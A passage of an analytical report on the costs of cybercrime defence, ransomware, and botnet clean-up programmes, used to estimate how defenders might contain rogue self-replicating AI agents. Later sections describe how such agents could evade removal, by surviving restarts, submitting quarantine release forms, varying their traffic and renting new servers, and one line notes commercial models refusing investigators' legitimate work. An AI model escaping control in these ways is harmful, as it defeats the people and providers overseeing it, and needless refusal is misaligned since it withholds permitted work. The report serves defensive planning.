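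Spam filtering by large email companies had a drawback that doesn't appear in anyone's security budget. A small firm that ran its own mail server had to buy filtering or put up with more spam, and the large companies' filters could mistake its outgoing mail for junk. This gave customers a reason to move to the large companies even if they would have preferred a smaller provider.

Filters also discard legitimate messages. Suppose an office receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 900 are spam. A filter that catches 99% of the spam lets nine messages through, which staff notice and delete in a total of 45 seconds. If the same filter discards one in 200 legitimate messages, the office loses one every other day. One of those could be a large order, and the office may never find out about it.

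### Why defence can cost more than criminals earn

Anderson and colleagues wrote their study at the request of Britain's defence ministry, after many people dismissed an earlier estimate of cybercrime as exaggerated. They distinguished four amounts. Criminal revenue is what offenders take in. Direct losses are what victims suffer, including stolen money and time spent resetting accounts. Indirect losses arise because the crime exists at all, for example when a bank keeps extra branch staff for customers who distrust its website. Defence costs cover filters, antivirus software, police work and the inconvenience defences cause, such as lost mail.

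The cost of a crime to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. It can far exceed what the criminal earns. For example, a thief who strips the lead from a church roof earns a little cash but leaves a repair bill of tens of thousands. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that a criminal earned at most 50 cents a year from each computer hijacked for a botnet. They roughly estimate that British users spent $500 million a year on cleaning up, or about $450 for each of the 1.1 million households with an infected machine.

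The table gives their worldwide estimates for the costs that they could not assign to a particular crime. They considered some of these accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and they scaled several up from British figures.

| Cost | Estimate per year | Who paid first |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning infected computers | $10 billion | The computers' users |
| Firms' general defences | $10 billion | Firms |
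| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion | Users, internet providers and software companies |
| Writing security updates | $1 billion | Software companies |
| Law enforcement | $400 million | Taxpayers |
| Clean-up by internet providers | $40 million | Internet providers |

Internet providers spent the least, although they can see infected devices that the owners can't. Users spent 250 times as much on cleaning up. This is to be expected if nobody makes the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost pay.

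Defence is also expensive because it has to cover everybody. A security update goes onto every machine, including those no criminal would have reached. Each time Google updated the core of its employees' operating system, restarting their computers cost it more than $1 million in lost work. The removal cost c × g in the formula for the daily burden works the same way.

Anderson and colleagues called the world "extremely inefficient" at fighting cybercrime. They cited a botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010, which earned its owners about $2.7 million while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. They recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and far more on catching criminals. But a high ratio of defence spending to criminal revenue doesn't prove waste, because good defence is one reason the revenue is low. Rao and Reiley pointed out that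 spam would have cost much more without the money firms had spent on stopping it. Total spending also doesn't show whether the next dollar would prevent more harm if it went to the police, which is what matters in deciding how to divide the money.

Seven years later, Anderson and several of the same colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Most people had switched from PCs to phones and many services had moved to the cloud, but the overall pattern had hardly changed. New kinds of computer crime still cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the botnets and other tools behind them cost tens of dollars.

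Payment fraud more than doubled in value but fell slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for so much more by card and online. Similarly, if businesses used ten times as many AI agents, the burden of rogue ones could triple and still shrink relative to the work agents did. People who gained nothing from the legitimate agents would still be worse off.

### Why totals in the trillions are unreliable

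Anderson and colleagues declined to add up the costs in their table. Some entries were precise and others were little better than guesses, so a total would have looked far more certain than it was. The total would also have depended mainly on what counted as cybercrime. The largest entry, tax fraud at $125 billion a year worldwide, was included only because people had started filing their tax returns online.

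Other organisations have been less cautious. The estimate that prompted the British study put Britain's losses at £27 billion a year, of which £21 billion fell on companies, mostly through espionage and stolen trade secrets. Anderson and colleagues found no obvious basis for the corporate figures. McAfee and CSIS's *Net Losses* put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $375–575 billion a year, including stolen money, stolen ideas and lost opportunities. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one firm's estimate of about $1 trillion for 2019 and another's forecast of $6 trillion for 2021. Cybercrime could hardly have grown sixfold in two years, so most of the difference must come from what the two firms counted.

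Even figures for single events can be badly wrong. Police said the Bredolab botnet had infected 30 million machines, but the evidence suggested about three million. One machine can appear under many internet addresses, which inflates such counts. Clayton (2019) notes in *Plus Ça Change* that the chipmaker TSMC first put its losses from one outbreak at $255 million and later cut the figure to $84 million. A future count of rogue agents could have the same errors, and the companies best able to produce one would often be selling protection against the agents.

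These problems also affect Sourbut's view that cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year and remains largely manageable. If the true figure is much lower, cybercrime is not evidence that the world can comfortably absorb costs that large.

### What ransomware gangs have collected

Ransom payments are easier to follow than most criminal income because victims usually pay in Bitcoin, which records every transfer on a public ledger. The company Chainalysis analyses such ledgers and adds up payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware gangs. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) instead uses the reports of suspicious transactions that American financial firms must file with the Treasury. These reports include some payments that were only attempted and omit many that no bank noticed.

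| Year | Payments, Chainalysis | Payments, FinCEN | Incidents, FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | Not comparable | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The Chainalysis figures for 2021 to 2023 come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Clayton put criminals' ransomware revenue for 2015–17 at $16 million in total. Payments therefore rose sharply within a few years, and have since moved up and down without a clear trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025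 total was somewhat below the totals for 2020 and 2021.

The 8% decline in that headline may not be real. Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after each year ends, and its total for 2024 rose from $813 million to $892 million. According to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, the total for 2022 rose by 24% after it was first published. The first estimate for 2025 was 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

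### Victims who refuse to pay

Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024 but earned about the same, because fewer victims paid. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites Chainalysis figures showing that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Part of the last drop may come from false claims of attacks, which make it look as though more victims are refusing to pay. In Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), an incident response firm says that some gangs republished old victims' names or copied names from other gangs' lists.

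Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, has recorded a gentler decline among its clients. The share that paid rose from 28% in early 2024 to 36% that spring, then fell to 20% in late 2025, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*. Paganini (2025) writes in *Ransomware payments hit record low* that the decline had lasted six years. A survey by the security company Sophos (2026) found higher rates, with 32% of organisations paying even in retail, the sector least likely to pay.

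| Who counted | Which victims | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims whom gangs claimed | 28% | $60,000 |
| Veeam, late 2025 | Coveware's clients | 20% | $325,000 |
| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations that answered its survey | At least 32% in every sector | $769,000 |

Better preparation explains part of the decline. Sophos found that 66% of organisations with encrypted data restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year. Victims have also learned that they gain very little by paying. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that when police seized the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found stolen data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a different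 gang had samples of them.

Gangs have adapted to each of these changes. Backups don't help a victim whose attacker threatens to publish files, so many gangs now steal data, sometimes without encrypting anything. Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in such cases in the second quarter of 2026, but a few paid a great deal. A gang called Silent Ransom targeted law firms, whose files are especially sensitive, and in some cases sent people into their offices dressed as IT staff. Such cases helped raise the average payment to $1.88 million, five times its level in the third quarter of 2025, while the median was almost unchanged at $150,000. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) had already described a split between cheap mass attacks on medium-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones.

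### What police takedowns achieved

The takedowns of 2023 and 2024 partly test Anderson and colleagues' advice to spend more on pursuing criminals. American authorities disrupted the ALPHV gang in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Together the two gangs had received more than a quarter of the payments FinCEN recorded for 2022–2024. Payments fell by a third in 2024, but the number of incidents fell by only 2%. Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) also reports that the number of attacks held steady that year.

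Takedowns seem to have reduced what criminals earned much more than what they attempted, although victims have also grown more reluctant to pay, which makes the effect of takedowns on earnings hard to isolate. Other gangs soon replaced those taken down. By the second quarter of 2026, neither ALPHV nor LockBit was among the five groups that Coveware encountered most often, and two of the five were new to its list. Chainalysis cites a count of as many as 85 active groups. Some of the newcomers are less competent, and one used encryption so weak that victims could sometimes recover their files for free. But with so many small groups, each takedown removes a smaller share of the total.

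Governments and companies have responded by targeting services that many gangs share. In 2025 they seized servers that distributed malicious software and imposed sanctions on hosting companies that tolerated criminals. They also disrupted IPIDEA, a proxy service that had helped botnets including Kimwolf. Chainalysis judges that these operations raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks. The operations are probably the best precedent for action against rogue agents, because an agent without an operator would still need somewhere to run.

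Specialist criminals break into company networks and sell the access to ransomware gangs. The average price of this access fell from about $1,400 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ, the firm that tracks these prices, attributes the fall to automation, AI tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Lower prices have not yet meant continued growth in the number of offers, which peaked in June 2025 and by January 2026 was only 4% higher than a year before. Valuable, high-level access still sells for high prices.

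### Recovery, downtime and insurance

A ransom transfers money from the victim to a criminal, whereas downtime destroys value. A 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover halted production in several countries and did about $2.5 billion of economic damage, three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis has found for that year. The casino company MGM paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 but put its damage at more than $100 million.

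Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, at $1.70 million, 11% more than a year earlier. A few very large cases can dominate this average, and the survey covers only organisations hit by ransomware. Still, the average moved in the opposite direction from ransom payments. Measuring the burden of ransomware by criminal revenue would suggest that it stopped growing around 2021.

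Insurance spreads these losses, and insurers can insist on better security in return. After ransomware claims mounted, insurers raised cyber insurance prices steeply in 2021 and 2022, and many began to require backups and a second login step. Prices later fell. Insurers also limited what they covered. Clayton describes how Zurich refused a $100 million claim from the food company Mondelez for damage by NotPetya, arguing that the worm was an act of war. The two companies settled in 2022, and Lloyd's of London told its insurers that year to exclude major state-backed attacks from their cyber policies.

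Rogue agents would be hard to insure against because a single replicating agent could damage thousands of policyholders in the same week. Fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can pay for one with premiums from policyholders elsewhere. Insurers would probably cap or exclude losses from rogue agents, as they did with state-backed attacks. Premiums would then be a low estimate of the burden, because victims would bear the excluded losses themselves. An exclusion that depended on who had launched the agent would be hard to apply if nobody could identify them.

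### Which threat rogue agents would resemble

API-based replicators most resemble spam. They depend on a few large companies that process everyone's requests, so one good detector could protect the whole internet at a very low cost per request. The drawbacks would also resemble those of spam filtering. A detector could block legitimate work, just as a spam filter can discard real mail. Hugging Face's investigators had this problem when commercial models refused to help them. Smaller model providers might also struggle to afford a good detector, which would push customers towards the largest ones.

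Unlike rogue agents, spam doesn't multiply. If a filter misses 1% of spam, readers lose a few seconds on each missed message, and the error has no further effect. If defenders removed 99% of a population of agents that doubled every five days, then stopped removing them, the population would return to its old size in 33 days. A steady error rate that is tolerable in an email filter would therefore be dangerous in a defence against replication. The comparison with spam is too pessimistic in one respect, though, because the computing power an agent needs costs far more than sending spam.

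Weight-based replicators on companies' own machines would be more like ransomware than spam. No central filter would block them before they reached their victims, and each organisation would have to find the intruder, rebuild its systems and cover the cost of its own downtime. Like ransomware gangs, these agents could also adapt their methods to each victim, as the Toronto worm did.

Two limits on ransomware would be weaker against agents. Victims can cut off a gang's income by refusing to pay, but an agent that runs on stolen processors has already taken what it needs by the time anyone notices. Ransomware also depends on people. In January 2020, a gang that Coveware was negotiating with went silent for several weeks, then explained that a virus had made the whole team ill. Coveware took this for an excuse, but later concluded that the gang had probably been working near the first outbreak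 of Covid-19. With some members too sick to work, the gang could neither negotiate nor deliver what it had promised. Illness would not stop copies of an agent, though they could all stop at once if they depended on the same model provider.

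## Trials and national programmes for cleaning infected devices

Owners of infected cameras and television boxes have much less reason to clean them than companies hit by ransomware have to restore their own systems, so somebody else has to find the devices and get the owners to act. Internet providers and governments have tried to do this since at least 2005. Their results are the best evidence so far on how fast defenders could remove replicating agents from household devices.

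### A randomised trial of quarantine

Mirai spreads by scanning the internet for devices with factory-set or easily guessed passwords. *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) reports that in 2016 Mirai's operators used hijacked devices to flood servers with traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites temporarily unreachable.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied Mirai infections at a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider received a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation. It could quarantine infected customers, limiting their connection to 41 approved domains, including webmail, online banking and antivirus tools. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice about the infection and how to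 remove it. They could restore the connection at once by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, or they could ask staff for help or wait 30 days.

From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They also tracked 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with a more technical notice, and two groups that it did not notify about such infections.

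| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, original notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper subsidiary brand, no notice (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

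NDTV reported that Anthropic's researchers cite clean-up rates of 92% with quarantine and 74% without any notice, and both figures match the paper. Most of the homes that cleared the infection under quarantine would have done so anyway. Quarantine added about 18 percentage points, or roughly seven homes in a group of 40. With groups this small, the true gain could be from about 3 to 33 points. Email notices had no measurable effect.

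The researchers counted customers as still infected if any sign of Mirai reappeared in the three weeks after the 14 days, so homes that were clean for only a few days did not count as successes.

### Why most infections cleared without a notice

Like Code Red, Mirai normally exists only in memory, so switching a device off and on removes it. In the group that received no notices, about 37% of infections disappeared from the monitoring data within an hour. Business customers' infections lasted longer, probably because offices leave routers, security cameras and conferencing equipment running all the time.

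Restarts don't explain why the devices stayed clean. When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six caught Mirai again, in an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, was not reinfected because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier group were found infected again during five months of later monitoring. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. Some quarantined customers had reset their routers, which can close a device off from the internet, but most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for three weeks.

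Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their computer, which cannot clean an infected camera. But around 40% of quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email.

Averaged over 14 days, the trial's removal rate was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 without. The rate without quarantine was about the same as the earlier estimate for company networks. Quarantine could stop a population from growing if it took more than about four days to double, so it might be just enough against the household replicators that Anthropic expects, or might fall short.

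Even that assumes the provider knows about every infected home. On a typical day, Shadowserver's list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers saw by monitoring unused internet addresses, which Mirai's random scans also reach.

### Six years of cleaning up Conficker

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. In January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the update. Infected computers looked for instructions at a list of web domains that changed every day. A group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking those domains before the attackers could use them. This largely cut the attackers off from the infected machines and gave defenders a record of those that tried to make contact.

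Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used those records to follow the infection in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. The attackers had abandoned the botnet early on, so the decline mostly reflects how quickly people cleaned or replaced their machines. In each country the number of infected machines rose to a peak, typically around the end of 2010, and then fell along the curve

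H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, a fall of 37% a year. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%.

At the median rate, the number of machines infected with Conficker takes 18 months to halve and almost ten years to fall to 1% of its peak. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it attacked, so the owners of infected machines were slower than average to upgrade.

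Conficker could still spread during those years, so its rate of decline equals the gap between the removal and replication rates, g − b in the steady-state formula. A decline of 37% a year puts that gap at only about 0.0013 a day. With a gap that small, the ten arrivals a day in the invented example would sustain about 7,800 live agents instead of 100.

Countries differed far more in how many machines became infected than in how quickly they cleaned them. At the peak, infections ranged from about 0.01% of broadband subscriptions to over 1%. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, a country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infection. Countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those of countries with low piracy and similar development.

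People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and clean-ups were among the strongest defences. Their evidence is a correlation, though, and it concerns the peak level of infection, not how quickly machines were cleaned afterwards. Conficker also switched off Windows updates on the machines it infected, so an automatic update had to arrive before the worm to protect a machine.

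### Whether national centres made a difference

By late 2011 several countries had programmes in which the state, industry or both helped internet providers warn and support infected customers. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had leading programmes, including Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea, with the rest. They found no visible effect on how fast Conficker spread, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. For the rate of decline, the p-value was 0.54, so the difference they saw could easily have arisen by chance.

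With so few programmes to compare, only a large effect would have stood out. Staff at the German centre told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker had happened before the centre opened. Providers may also have ignored the warnings they received, because a botnet without a controller seemed harmless. Asghari and colleagues thought this was a mistake. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, although the overlap was only 6% when they compared the records day by day.

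Results in the Netherlands and Finland were more encouraging. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers had voluntarily started their own programmes, home internet providers' share of the country's Conficker infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. Providers' shares changed much less in the other countries with programmes. In Finland, the national computer emergency team, telecoms regulator and main providers had worked together on notices and cleaning since 2005, and the country's infection rates stayed low. Both cases fit the trial's finding that an active provider can speed up cleaning, though neither proves that the programme was responsible.

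### Who did the work in Germany and Japan

Germany's centre, botfrei, opened in September 2010. According to Kraft (2010), the idea came from the internet provider 1&1. The industry association eco ran the service with the federal security office, BSI. Japan had earlier programmes for infected computers, and in February 2019 it started NOTICE, which looks for devices that attackers could easily hijack. Parliament first had to change the law so that NICT, a national research institute, could try to log into other people's devices.

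| Task | Germany's botfrei | Japan's NOTICE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the devices | Internet providers | NICT |
| Warning the owners | Internet providers | Internet providers |
| Supplying a fix | Antivirus companies, free of charge | Device makers |
| Public funding | Interior ministry, in part | Communications ministry and NICT |
| Carrying out the fix | Customers, with a call centre to help | Mostly customers |

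Botfrei attracted many users. Within three months, eco announced its 100,000th cleaned computer (CircleID, *eco*, 2010). By the end of January 2011, people had activated one of the free cleaning tools 386,458 times, according to Gözenoglu and Morawe, who worked on the support team. But there was no comparison group, so these figures don't show how many computers would have been cleaned anyway. In the Mirai trial, three-quarters of a provider's infected customers would have counted as successes even if the provider had done nothing.

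NOTICE is mainly preventive. According to Eto and Kasama, NICT tries about 600 combinations of user name and password on devices at 112 million internet addresses, which belonged to 82 participating providers by December 2023. When a login works, NICT tells the provider, which can match the address to a customer. Providers received 61,845 such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The number of devices with weak passwords on two common remote-login services fell from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 three years later, a drop of 32%. People connected new vulnerable devices in the meantime, so owners must have dealt with more devices than the net fall suggests, although some old devices would have gone out of use without any warning.

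### Programmes up to 2026

Japan made NOTICE permanent. From April 2024, NICT's duties also included finding devices that had faulty built-in software or were already infected. Takashima (2026) reports in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* that by December 2025 the project had 96 internet providers and ten device makers taking part.

NOTICE's largest recent successes required little or no action from device owners. One provider that serves apartment blocks had installed wall-mounted routers with a security hole. After it blocked access to them from the internet, detections fell by about 90%. In another case, a manufacturer distributed corrected software while NOTICE sent warnings, and the average number of hosts detected fell from 6,000 to 2,000.

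Warnings alone did much worse. Takashima describes a test in which only 5% of participants recognised that the warning email concerned them. Most of the others either missed it or took it for junk mail. Of those who read it, 83% found it suspicious. This helps explain why email made no difference in the Mirai trial.

Germany still relies partly on letters and emails. BSI collects data on infected devices and passes it to providers, who write to their customers (BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider* explains what to do next). In 2019 it reported up to 110,000 infections a day to providers, according to BSI's *Botnets*. In December 2024, BSI acted without waiting for owners and cut off up to 30,000 television boxes and other devices from the criminals' servers (Paganini 2024, *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox*). The devices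 had been sold with malicious software already installed. The software could no longer receive orders, but it was still on the devices.

Japan announced an alliance of public bodies and companies in July 2026 to combat criminals who route their traffic through household devices, a problem that seven years of scanning had evidently not removed. About 3 billion yen of the country's online-banking fraud losses in 2024 involved such devices, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Promoting Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyberattacks That Abuse Household IoT Devices* (2026).

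### The cost of cleaning one home

None of these programmes appears to have published a cost per cleaned device. The Mirai trial provides enough data for a rough estimate of one part of that cost, staff time on the phone. Of the 40 customers in the randomised quarantine group, 21 contacted the help desk. Calls to the German centre lasted 20 to 30 minutes on average. If calls in the trial took 25 minutes and staff cost $40 an hour, the 21 calls cost about $350, or $9 per quarantined customer. But only about seven of the 40 homes were clean because of the quarantine, so each additional clean home cost about $50, roughly the price of a new television box.

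That leaves out detection, emails, the quarantine system and costs to customers. Of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, 11 asked for a paid technician, 18 said they couldn't work and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. Losing a few customers could cost a provider more than all the phone calls. Çetin and colleagues noted that only a fraction of providers used quarantine, and suggested that governments might have to make providers responsible for acting.

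Providers have better reasons to act when they supplied the device. Noroozian notes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that many of the hijacked devices are the providers' own routers. A provider can usually update those remotely, without phoning customers or relying on them to understand the problem.

### Devices that nobody maintains

Home internet providers are in a good position to find infected household devices. They held about 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues classified worldwide, and in Japan 82 companies covered 112 million addresses. The main difficulty is the devices that remain after the easy ones are dealt with. More than nine in ten of the devices whose web login pages NICT could get past in December 2025 had gone on sale before a 2019 security standard took effect. Some have no fix, and providers told NICT that they can't usefully warn a customer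 who has no way to solve the problem.

Many of these devices are also never switched off, so the restarts that cleared so many Mirai infections would be less common among them. Kumari's *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* quotes a Kaspersky manager who describes cheap connected devices as "always on, rarely monitored and seldom updated".

The machines that stayed infected with Conficker did limited damage because nobody was sending them commands. A replicating agent wouldn't need commands, so even a small number of infected devices could reinfect the cleaned homes. Blocking the remaining infected devices at the provider, as the Japanese apartment company did, would be safer than waiting for their owners to replace them.

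### How an agent could defeat the same methods

An agent that saved itself to permanent storage would survive a restart, so most of the natural clean-up seen in the Mirai trial might disappear. Çetin and colleagues expected success rates to fall as malicious software gained this ability, and the first examples had appeared by 2018. Disconnecting the device would still work. A weight-based replicator would also take hours or days to return, compared with minutes for Mirai, so the owner or provider would have time to fix the vulnerability.

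Quarantine stops an agent from spreading even before anyone finds the infected device. But the trial's provider restored a connection as soon as somebody submitted the form, and it could not check whether the home was clean. An agent that can break into a device could probably also fill in the form. The provider withdrew the option of release by form after two further quarantines within 30 days, which would limit how often an agent could restore its own connection, but staff would then have to handle the case.

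Agents that change their behaviour would be harder to find. Researchers recognise Mirai by an oddity in its scanning traffic that other malicious software lacks. NICT counted between about 730 and 11,500 infected devices in Japan at different times in 2024, and more than half lacked Mirai's traits. By March 2026, only about 30% of the Japanese devices probing a common remote-login service looked like Mirai, according to JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026). People made those changes over several years, but an adaptive agent like Guan and colleagues' Toronto worm could vary its traffic much sooner. It might also have no central server, in which case defenders could not compile a list of infected machines as they did for Conficker.

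The results carry over least well to agents on rented servers. Hosting companies held only 0.22% of the Mirai-infected addresses, so the trial and the national programmes provide little evidence about such servers. There is also no infection to clean on a server that the agent pays for. Removal should be easier there, because the hosting company owns the machine and can shut it down without the customer's help, but the agent can then rent another server elsewhere. If companies closed each account after a day and the agent needed an hour to open another, it would still be running 96% of the time. Defenders would have to stop it from opening new accounts, which none of these programmes has tried to do.

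## Rules that assign the cost of defence

The clean-up programmes relied on internet providers and device owners to act, whether or not they had a financial reason to. A law can create that reason by making one party pay. Existing laws already set out who pays for scams, insecure devices and faulty software, though lawmakers did not write them with replicating agents in mind.

| Who pays first | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
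|---|---|---|
| Banks | UK refunds for payment scams | In force since October 2024 |
| Device makers | UK ban on default passwords | In force since April 2024 |
| Device and software makers | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
| Device and software makers | Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
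| Cloud companies | US draft rule on checking foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, not finalised |
| AI developers | SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft |
| Ransomware victims | UK ban on some ransom payments | Government plan announced in July 2025 |

### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks people into sending money from their own bank accounts. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Refunds then depended on a voluntary code. Banks that had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' losses, and most of the others refunded 17%.

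Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund scam victims for most transfers between British accounts. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five working days, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost. The victim's bank may withhold up to £100, need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, and can refuse careless customers unless a vulnerability made the scam hard for them to resist.

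The biggest change was splitting the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing, although they can see when an account takes in money from strangers and sends it straight on. Both banks now have a reason to stop the payment, and neither has to wait for the police to find the criminal.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reported that firms refunded £316 million in the first 18 months, 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The table shows the estimated annual effects for customers and for payment firms.

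| Effect | Customers | Payment firms |
|---|---|---|
| Less fraud | Gain £34 million | Gain £39 million |
| Refunds cover more of the losses | Gain £39 million | Lose £39 million |
| Prevention, claims handling and administration | Not measured | Lose £44–56 million |
| Total | Gain £73 million | Lose £44–56 million |

Society as a whole gained £17–29 million on these figures. Firms refunded a larger share of a smaller loss, so they paid out the same amount as before. Their extra cost was mostly prevention, at £31–42 million.

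The evaluation had no comparison group, since the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst, but unusually high rates often fall without any new policy. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objected that fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. It counts scams when a bank closes the claim, so its figure includes older investment scams that victims were slow to discover. But Frontier's count, which uses the date of the payment, misses recent scams that victims have not yet noticed.

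Displacement is a bigger problem, because the rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, and losses on those rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused the whole rise, and scams that victims had yet to report fell as much as the others, the net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thought the true effect was probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown. Rogue agents could move abroad more easily than scammers, who need a victim willing to make an international transfer.

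Banks rejected only 3% of claims because customers had not taken enough care, and the share has not risen. This is weak evidence against some critics' prediction that customers would become careless once they knew they would get their money back, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule.

Banks also complain that they alone pay, although most scams start on websites or by phone. The Payment Systems Regulator wants technology and telecoms companies to do more, and plans to publish data on the platforms that scammers use. Singapore's rules for phishing scams, in force since December 2024, also cover telecoms companies. A bank that failed in its duties is first in line to pay, followed by a telecoms company that failed in its own. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

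### How a charge reaches customers

A company that has to pay for defence can raise its prices, accept lower profits or cut spending elsewhere. For a charge on each unit sold in a competitive market, the standard formula for the share that customers end up paying is

S / (S + D)

where S is the percentage by which sellers reduce supply when the price they receive falls by 1%, and D is the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a government charges every cloud company $2 a month per server, S is 3 and D is 1. Customers would pay $1.50 of the charge through higher prices. If only one company had to pay, its customers could easily switch to another, so D would be much higher for that company and it would have to absorb most of the $2.

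Some costs hardly depend on the number of customers. A bank needs roughly the same fraud-detection system for one million customers as for two million, so the system's cost may not affect prices at first. It reduces profits and burdens small firms most. If some small firms close, the remaining firms can charge more.

The British results partly fit this. At most firms in Frontier's sample, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%. Larger firms called the costs manageable but said these reduced their margins and left less to invest in new products. If firms eventually passed on all of the £44–56 million, each British adult would pay about £1 a year.

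Customers can also lose time. Before the rule began, the Payment Systems Regulator (2023) included the extra friction in making payments in its cost estimates. Frontier found that friction had increased, mainly for riskier payments, but saw little evidence of serious harm. It could not estimate the monetary value of the delays, so the table has no figure for them.

### Makers of devices and software

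Britain's ban on default passwords targets the weakness that Mirai exploited. Since 29 April 2024, companies have not been allowed to sell connected consumer devices with a shared or easily guessed password. They must also provide a contact for people who find security flaws, and state how long they will supply updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law sets no minimum update period, so a manufacturer can comply by stating a very short one.

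Such a rule will take years to affect the number of infected homes, because it applies only to new sales. Japan's experience is encouraging, since most of the vulnerable devices that researchers found there predate its 2019 security standard. But that may be partly because attackers have had longer to find flaws in older devices.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers devices and most software. Manufacturers will generally have to supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

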